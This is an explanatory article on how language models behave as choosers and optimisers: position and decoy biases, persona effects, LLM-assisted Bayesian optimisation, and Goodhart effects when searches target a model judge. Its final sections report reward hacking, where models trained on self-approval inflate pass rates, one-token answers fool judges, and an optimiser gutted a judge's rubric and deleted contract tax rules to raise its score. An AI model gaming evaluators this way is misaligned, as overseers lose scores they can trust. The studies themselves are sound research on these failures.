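Order generally mattered more once price and rating were equal, which suggests that models partly use it to break ties. Breaking a tie by position does the user no harm if the two products are equally good for them. Results from newer models partly fit this explanation. *Maya a1* (2026) tested simple classification questions with the options in every rotation. Gemma 4 31B changed its answer on at most 2.4% of these questions and got about 97% to 99% of them right. By contrast, *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two qualities an AI update should improve, a question with no agreed answer. Swapping the options reversed the choice in 19% of pairs for GPT-5.6 Terra and 46% for Claude Sonnet 5.

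Tie-breaking can't explain every order effect, though. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a sound piece of machine-learning research with a version that contained a planted flaw. Leading models often picked the sound version in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, it identified the flaw in 92% of its explanations for the right answer. The model could find the flaw, but whether it did depended on which version came first.

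When agents search for information, the order of the results can also determine what they read. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) varied whether a document supporting a wrong answer came before or after one supporting the right answer in the search results. The order changed the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. With the misleading document first, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it also opened the correct document, but did so in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

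Order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models when they received all the documents in full at the start. The two conditions also differed in how much evidence the models saw, so the comparison isn't exact. It suggests that a loop should give the model every candidate's full details instead of letting it decide which to open.

### Adding a candidate nobody wants

Adding an option the model doesn't choose can change its choice among the others, even when the program doesn't rescale any scores. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a tool that tests choices for contradictions, gives an example from job screening. GPT-4o-mini chose to give an applicant a phone interview instead of putting the application on hold. When the program added "reject" as a third option, the model switched to "hold", which was now the middle option. Psychologists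 call this the compromise effect.

The tool's developers looked for such reversals in five business tasks, each with 50 combinations of case and prompt. They found 15 in job screening, 9 in content moderation, 8 in procurement, 3 in customer support and 2 in handling IT alerts. Asking the same question again would rarely have revealed the problem. When they repeated each question 20 times with more randomness in the model's answers, only 8% to 12% of the sets of options produced mixed answers.

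A decoy has a more predictable effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) added a third job applicant who was worse than one of the two original applicants on every qualification, but not worse than the other. The models then became more likely to choose the applicant who beat the decoy. People make the same mistake, as *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) notes.

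A program can prevent the decoy effect by removing every candidate that isn't Pareto-optimal before the model sees the list. That doesn't stop the compromise effect, because an extreme candidate, such as the cheapest and slowest flight, can be Pareto-optimal.

### Personas and past choices that should matter

Reusens and colleagues also gave the models two descriptions of the user. One described a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible", and the other a business traveller whose company would pay for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible.

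With the student persona, Gemini chose entirely by price, and Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of pairs. That follows the instruction, but a real student might pay slightly more for a refundable booking. With the business traveller persona, the value of club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. In the 2015 study, business travellers valued it at HK$513 and leisure travellers at HK$411.

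Gemini's figure of HK$92,562 for breakfast and cocktails is so large because the calculation divides by the price coefficient, which is close to zero when price hardly affects the choice. No room cost more than HK$3,200, so the figure doesn't mean that Gemini would pay that much. Ignoring the price is a fair reading of a prompt in which somebody else pays.

Past choices are harder to interpret. After three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Three examples of choosing the cheaper room lowered the value of club access for all three models, but raised the value of the view. Ellis and Huang found that a person's past choices guided an agent at least as well as written instructions, but three hotel bookings can fit more than one preference. Someone who took the more expensive room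 three times may have wanted the harbour view, not luxury in general.

When the researchers combined the business persona with three examples of expensive choices, Gemini began to favour higher prices for their own sake. Neither the persona nor the examples justified this, since even a company that covers every expense gains nothing by paying more for the same room.

Cherep and colleagues saw similar overreactions in six models, which treated a stated preference almost as an absolute rule. When the researchers added "The user is on a tight budget", price dominated the choice and ratings lost most of their influence. A sentence saying that the user valued expert recommendations made the models follow an endorsement almost every time.

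### Personas that shouldn't matter

*Principled Personas* (2025) proposes a test for personas that are irrelevant to the task, such as a person's name in a maths problem. The researcher measures how much each persona changes the model's performance and reports the worst result, which should ideally be zero. If the researcher reported the average instead, a persona that helps could hide one that hurts. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in which irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points.

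*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) kept the decision fixed and changed only the persona. Every player in its Risk-like board game had to conquer the whole map. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, played 50 personas. For each persona, the model set weights for rules such as "attack when you have at least twice as many units", and a program used the weights to choose moves.

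When the researchers asked for the weights directly, the persona changed them very little. They then had the model answer a personality questionnaire in character and used a fixed scoring rule to convert its answers into weights. These weights differed much more between personas and fitted them better, and personas with a talent for strategy won more often. So a persona may have little effect in one version of a program and change the decision in another. A developer who adds a line such as "You are a university registrar" would need to test it with the same questions the loop will use.

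### Does the model have preferences of its own?

Without a persona or a preference statement, a model's choice depends on its built-in tendencies. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied these tendencies in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper that tested open models, mostly with 7 to 27 billion parameters. One of their tests was the dictator game, in which a player decides how to split a pot of money with someone who has no say.

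The researchers interpreted the results with a standard model of inequality aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For a player who gives away a share *p* of the pot, up to one half, the utility is

*U* = (1 − *p*) − *β*(1 − 2*p*)

The first term is what the player keeps. The second is a penalty for having more than the other person, scaled by *β*. Giving away another dollar costs the player a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so the best choice is an equal split if *β* is above one half and giving nothing if it is below.

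Most of the models split the money about equally, and their estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than experiments usually find in people. But they kept more when the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange. Switching from the first person to the third also changed the results, and personas had a smaller effect. In this formula, a prompt that lowered *β* from 0.55 to 0.45 would change the best gift from half the pot to nothing.

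The models' reasoning showed that they sometimes recognised the games from economics texts, so an equal split may reflect what a model has read about the game as well as any general tendency towards fairness. The model's apparent preferences were less stable in a second task, where it accepted or rejected a series of job offers.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) tested whether models can stand in for people in a game where two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, with a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other player. Nearly all the methods tested failed to reproduce the range of people's answers, partly because of the language of the prompt and the role assigned to the model. The choices of a model playing a business traveller are therefore weak evidence of what business travellers want.

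### What averaging can and can't remove

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the model about each pair twice, once in each order. A list of eight products has 40,320 possible orders, but eight rotations are enough to put every product in every position once.

Averaging a model's choices over both orders cancels the advantage of position but can hide how strong a preference is. In a logit model, suppose A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's utility. The model then picks A 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% when B does. The average is 55%, although it would be 73% without position bias. A still wins, but the model looks almost indifferent. A model that always picks the first option averages 50%, as Buecheler and colleagues point out, and so does an indifferent one.

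A program could instead count a win only when both orders agree. With Claude Sonnet 5, that would leave 46% of the pairs in *The Assistant's Ideal Self* without a winner. Position bias can also depend on what the candidates contain. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), model judges called two identical texts a tie in both orders, but order affected their verdicts once one text displayed citations. A test with identical candidates may therefore miss position bias, so a developer has to swap the real ones.

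Averaging over paraphrases reduces the effect of any one wording but leaves a bias that all the wordings share, like the persistent discrepancy in Ford and colleagues' audit. For example, all three rewordings of the hotel descriptions mention the club's breakfast and cocktails, so an average over them would still include all the value that this detail adds. Removing the detail halves the value of club access.

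A developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the most appealing winner has in effect picked the winner. Choosing the wording before seeing any results prevents this, but it doesn't ensure that the wording works well. In PrefGraph's tests, a prompt with if-then rules gave consistent choices in every procurement case but in only 60% of the job-screening cases. The developer also has to fix the version of the model. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the row the shopping agent chose most often switched from the bottom to the top.

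Whatever the prompt, the program can report how much the choice varies. If flight C wins under 19 of 20 combinations of wording and order, the program can book it. If C wins 11 times and B wins 9, the program should show the traveller both. Rankings tend to be more stable than amounts. When Buecheler and colleagues reworded the task in four ways, the ranking of most sales messages stayed the same, but the price increases that the strongest messages could offset changed by up to about 8 percentage points.

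A small spread in the model's choices shows only that they are stable under the prompt changes that were tested. If all 20 prompts name the airlines and the model favours one of them, it can choose the same flight every time because of a preference the traveller doesn't share.

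## Does the model learn from the results of its earlier choices?

Older models often didn't learn from the results of their earlier choices. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about as many useful genes when researchers shuffled the results of its earlier tests as when they gave it the true ones. Some newer models can learn from results when they write code to analyse them. But much of their advantage still comes from prior knowledge, which can lead to poor choices when a problem only looks like a familiar one.

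### How Bayesian optimisation learns

Bayesian optimisation is the natural comparison because it has an explicit rule for learning from each result. Suppose an engineer is looking for the nozzle temperature that gives 3D prints the best finish, and each test print takes several hours. Before testing, the engineer expects the finish to score about 60, give or take 10, at any temperature. The first print, at 220°C, scores 80.

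The surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, now predicts the quality at every other temperature. It assumes that similar temperatures give similar results. A common formula for the correlation between two temperatures *d* degrees apart is

*ρ* = exp(−*d*² / 2*ℓ*²)

where *ℓ* controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After one precise measurement, the prediction and its uncertainty are

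prediction = 60 + *ρ* × (80 − 60)

uncertainty = 10 × √(1 − *ρ*²)

Near 220°C, the prediction is close to 80 and the uncertainty is small. Far from it, they return to the original 60 and 10.

An acquisition rule turns these numbers into a choice. One popular rule, the upper confidence bound, gives each candidate a score of

prediction + *β* × uncertainty

and tries the candidate with the highest score. Here are three temperatures with *ℓ* = 15 and *β* = 2.

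| Temperature | Correlation with 220°C | Prediction | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227°C | 0.90 | 77.9 | 4.4 | 86.8 |
| 235°C | 0.61 | 72.1 | 8.0 | 88.0 |
| 250°C | 0.14 | 62.7 | 9.9 | 82.5 |

Of these, the program tries 235°C. The prediction for 227°C is higher, but a print there would reveal less. With *β* at 1, the program would explore less and choose 227°C. After the print at 235°C, the program adds the result to the data, recalculates every prediction and chooses again. If 235°C scores only 65, for example, the prediction for 240°C falls too.

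A language model can take over any of these jobs. LLAMBO, a system from 2024, uses one to suggest the first trials, propose later ones and predict their results. Other systems have the model choose the acquisition rule or the part of the search space to explore. When the model replaces the surrogate, the program adds the results to the prompt as text instead of using a formula to update the predictions, and the model may or may not use them.

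### Shuffling the results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this with BioDiscoveryAgent, an earlier system in which a language model decides which genes to switch off in human cells. They used five existing datasets, each with measurements for more than 18,000 genes. Between 654 and 943 genes in each dataset were hits, meaning switching them off had a large enough effect on the trait under study. The model chose 128 genes in each of five rounds and saw the results before choosing again.

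In a second version, the researchers paired each tested gene with another gene's result, so the prompt contained the same measurements but no longer showed which gene had produced each one. The table shows the average number of hits over five runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and for two methods that don't use a language model to choose genes. Linear UCB predicts each gene's effect as a weighted sum of numerical features and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

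| Dataset | Claude, true results | Claude, shuffled results | Random choice | Linear UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23.8 | 110 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 26.0 | 98 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 51 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 | 75 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 87 |

False results should mislead a model that relies on them, for instance by steering it towards relatives of genes that had no effect. Claude did about as well with false results as with true ones, so its choices must have come mainly from what it had learned about genes in training. That knowledge helped on IL2 and IFNG, where Claude found two to three times as many hits as random choice. It didn't help on the Sanchez dataset, and four rounds of true results didn't make up for the lack of useful knowledge.

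Linear UCB used the results to find 75 hits on Sanchez, so they did contain useful information. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B, used them no better than Claude did. All three models found slightly more hits in total with shuffled results than with true ones.

Five runs per dataset may be too few to detect a small benefit from true results. Shuffling also didn't change the list of tested genes, so a model could still use it to avoid repeats. The experiment shows that these models didn't learn which kinds of gene worked, the part of the feedback that matters most for the next choice.

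### Do classical methods always win?

According to the paper's abstract, classical methods "consistently outperform LLM agents", but the results in its tables are more mixed. Linear UCB beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all five datasets. The Gaussian process beat Claude only on IL2, where the Gaussian process found 139 hits. On the other four datasets, it found between 20 and 33 hits, fewer than random choice.

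The comparison also depends on the features that describe the genes. On IL2, Linear UCB found 35 hits with features extracted from Llama, 93 with features from Qwen and 110 with features designed for genes. With Llama's features, it beat the Llama agent on only three of the five datasets. A laboratory would have to choose a method and a set of features before knowing which combination works. The claim is also based only on the gene tasks, because Gupta and colleagues didn't run the plain agent on their three molecule datasets, where it could have proposed molecules outside the library.

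They also built a hybrid called LLMNN ("LLM-guided nearest neighbour"), in which the language model names only five genes per round and a program fills the batch with the untested genes most similar to them. With Claude Sonnet 4, the best version found 179 hits on the IL2 dataset, compared with 65 for an agent that chose every gene itself with the help of a similarity search. It beat that agent on four of the five datasets, but beat Linear UCB on only two.

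Both parts of the hybrid contributed. When the researchers replaced the model's five genes with random ones, the IL2 result fell from 179 to 76, and results on every other dataset fell too. But 76 is still more than the 65 that the Claude agent found by choosing every gene itself, so a simple similarity rule was more useful on this dataset than the agent's choices. The rule was less useful for molecules, where Linear UCB beat LLMNN on two of the three datasets.

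### How the program asks for a prediction

A language model can also predict results for an acquisition rule to use. Lei and Cooper (2026) found in *Elicitation Matters* that these predictions depend on how the program asks for them, much as a model's choices between products depend on the prompt.

In one experiment, several models received a few points from a hidden function and had to predict its value elsewhere. A correct hint about the function's type, such as "bell-shaped", made the predictions more accurate, while a false hint made them worse. A hint therefore acts like a prior, the assumption a Bayesian method starts with before it sees any data. This lets an engineer add knowledge in a sentence instead of an equation, but a mistaken sentence will distort the predictions even when the measurements are correct.

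The prompt format also mattered. When the model predicts values for 227°C, 235°C and 250°C in three separate prompts, each prediction depends only on the measurements. When it predicts all three in one list, each prediction also depends on the ones before it, so an early error can spread. Lists gave more coherent curves but were less faithful to the measurements.

An acquisition rule also needs an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. Lei and Cooper compared the models' uncertainty with the range of functions that fitted the points. With a neutral prompt, the two often matched poorly, and the models were sometimes more certain where the fitted functions varied more. Adding a warning that many functions could fit so few points improved the match when the models gave one value per prompt, but helped much less when they gave a list.

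The researchers then revealed 20 measurements one by one. The models' confidence fell at first and later recovered. Confidence shouldn't fall when the measurements are precise, because each new point can only rule out functions that fit the earlier ones. Confidence fell earlier when the most informative points came first.

The order of the measurements could also change the final predictions. A Gaussian process with fixed settings gives the same predictions for the same 20 measurements in any order. If they use a language model, two laboratories with identical results could choose different next experiments because they ran the earlier ones in a different order.

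Lei and Cooper tested the consequences in three optimisation problems, using a different model for each and 10 runs per condition. The models predicted values without step-by-step reasoning.

The first problem was the Branin function, a standard test with two inputs and three equally good solutions. The researchers described it in the prompt as an unknown function, but the search still had lower regret with GPT-4o's predictions than with those of a Gaussian process. When they moved the solutions but kept the function's shape and starting values similar, the advantage disappeared. GPT-4o had probably benefited from familiarity with the usual Branin function, which appears in many papers and code libraries. Success on a well-known function is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn from results.

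In the second problem, Qwen3.5-397B helped tune XGBoost, a widely used prediction program, to estimate house prices. It made the fastest early progress when asked for one value at a time, but SMAC3, a conventional tuning program, had the best final result. The prompt didn't name the dataset, so general knowledge of XGBoost was probably enough for the early lead.

GPT-5.4 did best on the third problem, battery design, where it predicted how an electrode's thickness and porosity would affect the energy a battery delivers at slow and fast discharge. It found good designs sooner than the conventional methods, and did better still when the prompt included general advice about porosity and fast discharge. The conventional methods received only numbers, so the comparison shows that it helps to know what the numbers represent.

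### Do newer models use results better?

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether language models reliably adapt their choices to experimental results, because recent studies have reached conflicting conclusions.

Researchers trained a specialised program on 1,349 past gene experiments to choose genes using the results so far, instead of relying on a language model to adapt. In one example, the program's fourth batch of 100 genes contained 11 hits when it had data on which earlier genes were hits, and 7 when it didn't.

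In their best system, a language model chooses the genes for the first three rounds and the specialised program chooses them after that. On 20 later experiments, this system found 27.7% of the hits after testing about 5% of the genes, more than either the language models or the specialised program found alone.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with conventional optimisers on a wider range of problems. In one setup, the model read the past results and wrote the next candidate directly. In the other, it worked as an agent that could write and run code before each trial. The table shows average scores (higher is better). TuRBO is a version of Bayesian optimisation that concentrates on a promising region.

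| Method | Test functions | Hyperparameter tuning | Database tuning | Chip design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with code | 0.661 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.544 |
| Same model, prompt only | 0.460 | 0.519 | 0.388 | 0.465 |
| Gaussian process | 0.497 | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.527 |
| TuRBO | 0.592 | 0.387 | 0.660 | 0.438 |
| Random choice | 0.216 | 0.273 | 0.219 | 0.106 |

The test functions are the best evidence of learning. The prompt gave their variables no meaning, so the agent had little information except the results, yet it beat every conventional method. On one chip-design task, the agent learned partly by writing its own surrogate model, a simple formula that it fitted to the layouts it had already tried and used to construct better ones.

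Prior knowledge still made a large difference. On six practical tasks, hiding the names of the problem and its variables lowered the agent's average score from 0.595 to 0.465. The scoring also rewards this knowledge. The quality of the best candidate so far, averaged over the run, makes up 70% of each score, so a method that starts well can outscore one that finishes slightly better.

Chen and colleagues also ran seven models as agents on one task from each area, including molecular design. Only GPT-6 Astra beat the Gaussian process on all five tasks. Three of the seven had a lower average than the Gaussian process, so a recent model isn't necessarily a good optimiser. On database tuning, Kimi K3 scored 0.032, while the Gaussian process scored 0.432.

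*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested language-model agents on hyperparameter tuning, the choice of settings for training another model. Classical methods beat the agents when both had to search the same fixed set of options, even though language models have read so much about tuning. The agents saw every earlier trial, yet they proposed settings that ran out of memory about as often as random search did. This is a clear failure to learn from results, although the largest language model tested had only 27 billion parameters.

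The best method in that study combined a language model with CMA-ES, a classical algorithm that learns which directions of change lead to improvement. The program shared the algorithm's full internal state with the language model, so the model didn't have to work out the trend from a list of trials. Even with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters, the combination beat all the purely classical methods. In a separate XGBoost test, *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) found that CMA-ES did slightly better on average than a language model, partly because CMA-ES could find unusual settings that the model wouldn't normally suggest.

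Choosing a useful experiment may be harder for models than interpreting one. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) asked agents to work out which variables affect which others when the variables had no meaningful names. Among errors the researchers could trace to a cause, 94.4% came from the design of the experiments when relationships were linear, and 84.5% when they were nonlinear. The agents did much better when given suitable evidence than when they had to collect it themselves.

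### When to stop following the model

If a model's knowledge helps most at the start, a program can follow its suggestions early and rely on a formula later. Chen and colleagues tried this by handing the search to TuRBO after the agent's first trials. The average score was 0.570, compared with 0.569 when the agent continued alone and 0.475 when TuRBO ran without the agent's first trials.

*LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) presents three ways to decide when to follow the model, all of which run a Gaussian process alongside it.

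In each trial, LLINBO-Transient randomly follows either the language model or the Gaussian process. The chance of following the Gaussian process grows with each trial and is *t*²/*T* in trial *t* of *T*, up to a maximum of 1. In a run of 100 trials, the language model makes about six of the choices on average, all within the first nine trials.

LLINBO-Justify checks each suggestion against the acquisition rule. In the printer example, the best score in the table is 88.0, for 235°C. If the program tolerates a shortfall of up to 5 points, it accepts a suggestion of 227°C, which scores 86.8, but rejects 250°C, which scores 82.5. The tolerance shrinks as the search goes on.

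LLINBO-Constrained uses the suggestion to adjust the Gaussian process. The program draws possible quality scores for the suggested temperature and keeps those above the best current prediction, which is 80. It then adds each kept score separately to the data, as if it were a real measurement, and averages the resulting predictions. If no draw exceeds 80, the program ignores the suggestion. About 16% of draws exceed 80 for 235°C, compared with 4% for 250°C. With ten draws, the suggestion therefore has some influence 83% of the time for 235°C and 34% for 250°C.

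### What "no harm" means

Chang and colleagues prove what they call a no-harm guarantee for all three methods. It concerns cumulative regret, the total gap between the best possible result and the results of the trials:

*R*(*T*) = Σ [ *f*(*x*\*) − *f*(*x*ₜ) ]

Here *f* is the true objective, *x*\* is the best candidate and *x*ₜ is the candidate in trial *t*. The theorem limits how fast this total can grow. For common kinds of smooth function, the total grows more slowly than the number of trials, *T*, so the average regret per trial approaches zero. If the total grew in proportion to √*T*, for example, the average would fall by a factor of ten between 100 trials and 10,000.

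The proof holds even if the language model's suggestions are random or deliberately bad. It works for LLINBO-Transient because the expected number of trials given to the model grows no faster than √*T*, and each bad trial can add only a limited loss. The proof for LLINBO-Justify instead limits the total tolerance over the run.

The theorem applies only if the objective is smooth in the way the Gaussian process assumes, its complexity has a known limit, and the measurement noise is rarely extreme. The guarantee may not apply if quality collapses suddenly at a certain temperature. It also holds only with high probability.

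The language model can still make a particular run worse despite the "no harm" guarantee. The guarantee allows a few wasted trials, which hardly matter among thousands but could use up much of a small budget. Chang and colleagues' own printing experiment had a budget of ten trials, and the schedule gave the language model about three of them on average. The model isn't guaranteed to help, either. In the simulations, the researchers also used a different formula for *β* from the one in the theorem, so the proof doesn't strictly cover those runs.

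The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. GPT-3.5 Turbo often stopped improving when used alone, and the combined methods generally beat both it and ordinary Bayesian optimisation. GPT-5 mini alone did about as well as Bayesian optimisation, but its results varied between problems. LLINBO-Constrained had the lowest regret on all three test functions.

Part of this gain could come from better starting points. To check, the researchers let GPT-5 mini choose the starting points and then ran ordinary Bayesian optimisation. This helped, but LLINBO-Transient and LLINBO-Constrained still had lower regret over 50 runs, so the model's later suggestions were useful too. But these were all textbook functions and the prompts described their shapes, so familiarity may have helped, as it did with Branin. The printing experiment avoided that problem, and stray threads of plastic nearly disappeared,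 but each method was run only once.

### Choosing the strategy instead of the trial

A language model can also influence the search without proposing any trials. *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models* (Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues, 2026) describes LMABO, in which the Gaussian process still makes all the predictions and Gemini 2.5 Flash only picks one of 12 acquisition rules before each trial. Gemini receives a summary of the search, including the best result so far, the number of trials left and how quickly the objective seems to vary.

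Across 50 problems, LMABO's regret over the whole run was on average 9.7% lower than the best single acquisition rule's. It switched rules often, choosing more cautious ones after an improvement and more exploratory ones when progress stalled. GPT-4o mini did about as well as Gemini, so the task doesn't seem to need an especially strong model.

LMABO depended heavily on an instruction in its prompt to avoid rules that had failed to improve the best result. Without that instruction, the model kept choosing rules that weren't working, even though it had the information it needed to abandon them. Average regret rose from 1.21 to 1.92 times that of the best method on each problem, which was worse than picking one of the 12 rules at random (1.43 times).

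*Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (Schwanke, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the work between a program and a language model. The program splits the search space into regions and scores each one with a formula that rewards good past results, large unexplored areas and variable results. It then picks regions at random, favouring those with higher scores. The language model proposes candidates within those regions and predicts which are worth testing.

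On 15 problems with several competing goals, this method did about as well as standard optimisers and consistently beat a language model that searched the whole space. The formula gives every region some chance of being selected, even if the model predicts poor results there. Wrong predictions about where the best solution lies can therefore waste trials, but they can't permanently keep the search away from the right region.

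## What happens when a search is aimed at the model's approval?

The model's approval score rises, but quality usually rises much less and can stall or fall. In a July 2026 experiment, training a small model to win its own approval raised the share of its answers that it approved from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. This happens partly because choosing the highest score favours candidates that the judging model overrates. The problem gets worse when the search, or the people who write the candidates, can find the judge's mistakes and build on them.

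### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a loop generates candidates whose true quality averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A model judge scores each one with an error that also averages 0 but has a standard deviation of 2. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve.

The scores then have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, so their standard deviation is about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6. Quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance and so, on average, for a fifth of the winning score, or 1.1. The other 4.5 points are error. The candidate with the highest quality among the 100 has an average quality of 2.5, so the average regret is 1.4.

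*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. A reference entry, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes the paper's example of three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85, so picking the option with the highest estimate tends to overstate its value.

If the size of the judge's errors is known, a program can estimate the winner's quality by dividing its score by five. This helps someone decide whether the winner is worth buying, but it doesn't change which candidate wins. Halving the judge's error raises the winner's quality from 1.1 to 1.8 with the original 100 candidates, slightly more than the increase to 1.7 from searching 10,000 candidates with the original judge.

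### When more searching makes the result worse

When the judge's errors follow a bell curve, a larger search still helps a little, but it may stop helping if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. A second hypothetical judge scores 999 of every 1,000 candidates perfectly and overrates the other by hundreds or thousands of points, regardless of the candidate's quality. The table shows averages for both judges.

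| Candidates | Best available quality | Winner's score, noisy judge | Winner's quality, noisy judge | Winner's quality, judge with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 0.00 |

The second judge is much better in a small search and useless in a very large one, where an overrated candidate almost always wins. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this fault, because a sample of 200 random candidates would include none of the huge errors 82% of the time.

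In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result for training a model against a learned reward. Stronger optimisation can keep increasing true utility if extreme errors in the reward are rare enough, but training can produce a very high reward with no gain in utility if the errors are heavy-tailed (extreme ones are much more common than under a bell curve).

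In these examples, the winner is never worse on average than a random candidate, because the errors are unrelated to quality. Real errors may correlate with poor quality, as when a judge overrates confident answers that leave out the problems, and the winner can then be worse than a random pick. If the loop builds new candidates from its winners, one overrated candidate can also lead to a whole generation of overrated candidates.

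The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical patterns that break down when policymakers rely on them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes. Selection can favour noise, as with the first judge. The usual link between score and goal can break down at extreme scores. An action can raise the score without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Finally, other people can exploit the measure for their own purposes.

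### Training a model to convince its judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from its own verdicts on its answers. In each round, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered 128 school maths questions four times each. It then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to favour answers like those it had accepted over those like the ones it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 other questions, using an answer key that was not used in training.

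If *a* is the share of answers that are right, the pass rate is

*a* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Before training, the model's accuracy *a* was 0.21, and the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. The pass rate was therefore 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65, or about 0.72. Training barely changed *a*, but the judge then accepted about 91% of wrong answers. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − *a*, so it can be inflated most when the model is usually wrong.

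Zhou also repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's pass rate wasn't inflated, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused the inflation.

The size of the effect depends on an unusual setup in which Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a short format with little reasoning. When Qwen3 models could reason normally, they got 76% to 88% of answers right, and the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 percentage points. With Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate was inflated in only three of five training runs.

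Selection alone can have the same effect. In a programming test, a smaller Qwen3 model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 problems and judged them itself. With one solution per problem, the share it approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. Picking the solution it rated highest of the 16 widened the gap to 59 points but raised the share of working solutions only from 27% to 29%.

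Zhou's most useful result is that requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison cut its acceptance of wrong maths answers to 1.2%. When told to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if uncertain, it still accepted 72%. The judge could see the candidate in both cases. When the training reward used an independent solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but training didn't make the model more accurate either.

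The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. In the programming test, it helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. It also requires an answer that a program can compare exactly, and choosing a flight has no such answer. A model could still write down the traveller's latest acceptable arrival time and price limit before it reads the airlines' offers. Zhou leaves such written criteria to future work.

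Judges have also accepted answers with almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that began, during training, to produce little more than openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. Some open models often accepted such answers, but OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1% on average on one of the datasets, and judges retrained on examples of the trick accepted almost none. This weakness may therefore matter little with a strong current judge. Zhou's wrong answers are harder to filter out because they look like complete solutions but contain arithmetic errors.

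### Rewriting the prompt until the score improves

A loop can also exploit a judge without any training, by rewriting a prompt. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of such loops in contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. One model rewrites the instructions, a program tests them on a set of cases, and the loop keeps the version that scores better.

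One early loop was meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's answers no longer contained ratings, and the program that read them filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The loop promoted the empty prompt, and only a person checking the results noticed the problem.

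That failure came from the harness, the code that runs the test and reads the answers, not from the judge's opinion. Other failures came from the labels. An import bug marked contracts as compliant when metadata was missing. An agent correctly reported that one of these contracts lacked required tax clauses, but the false label caused this answer to be marked wrong. As a result, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

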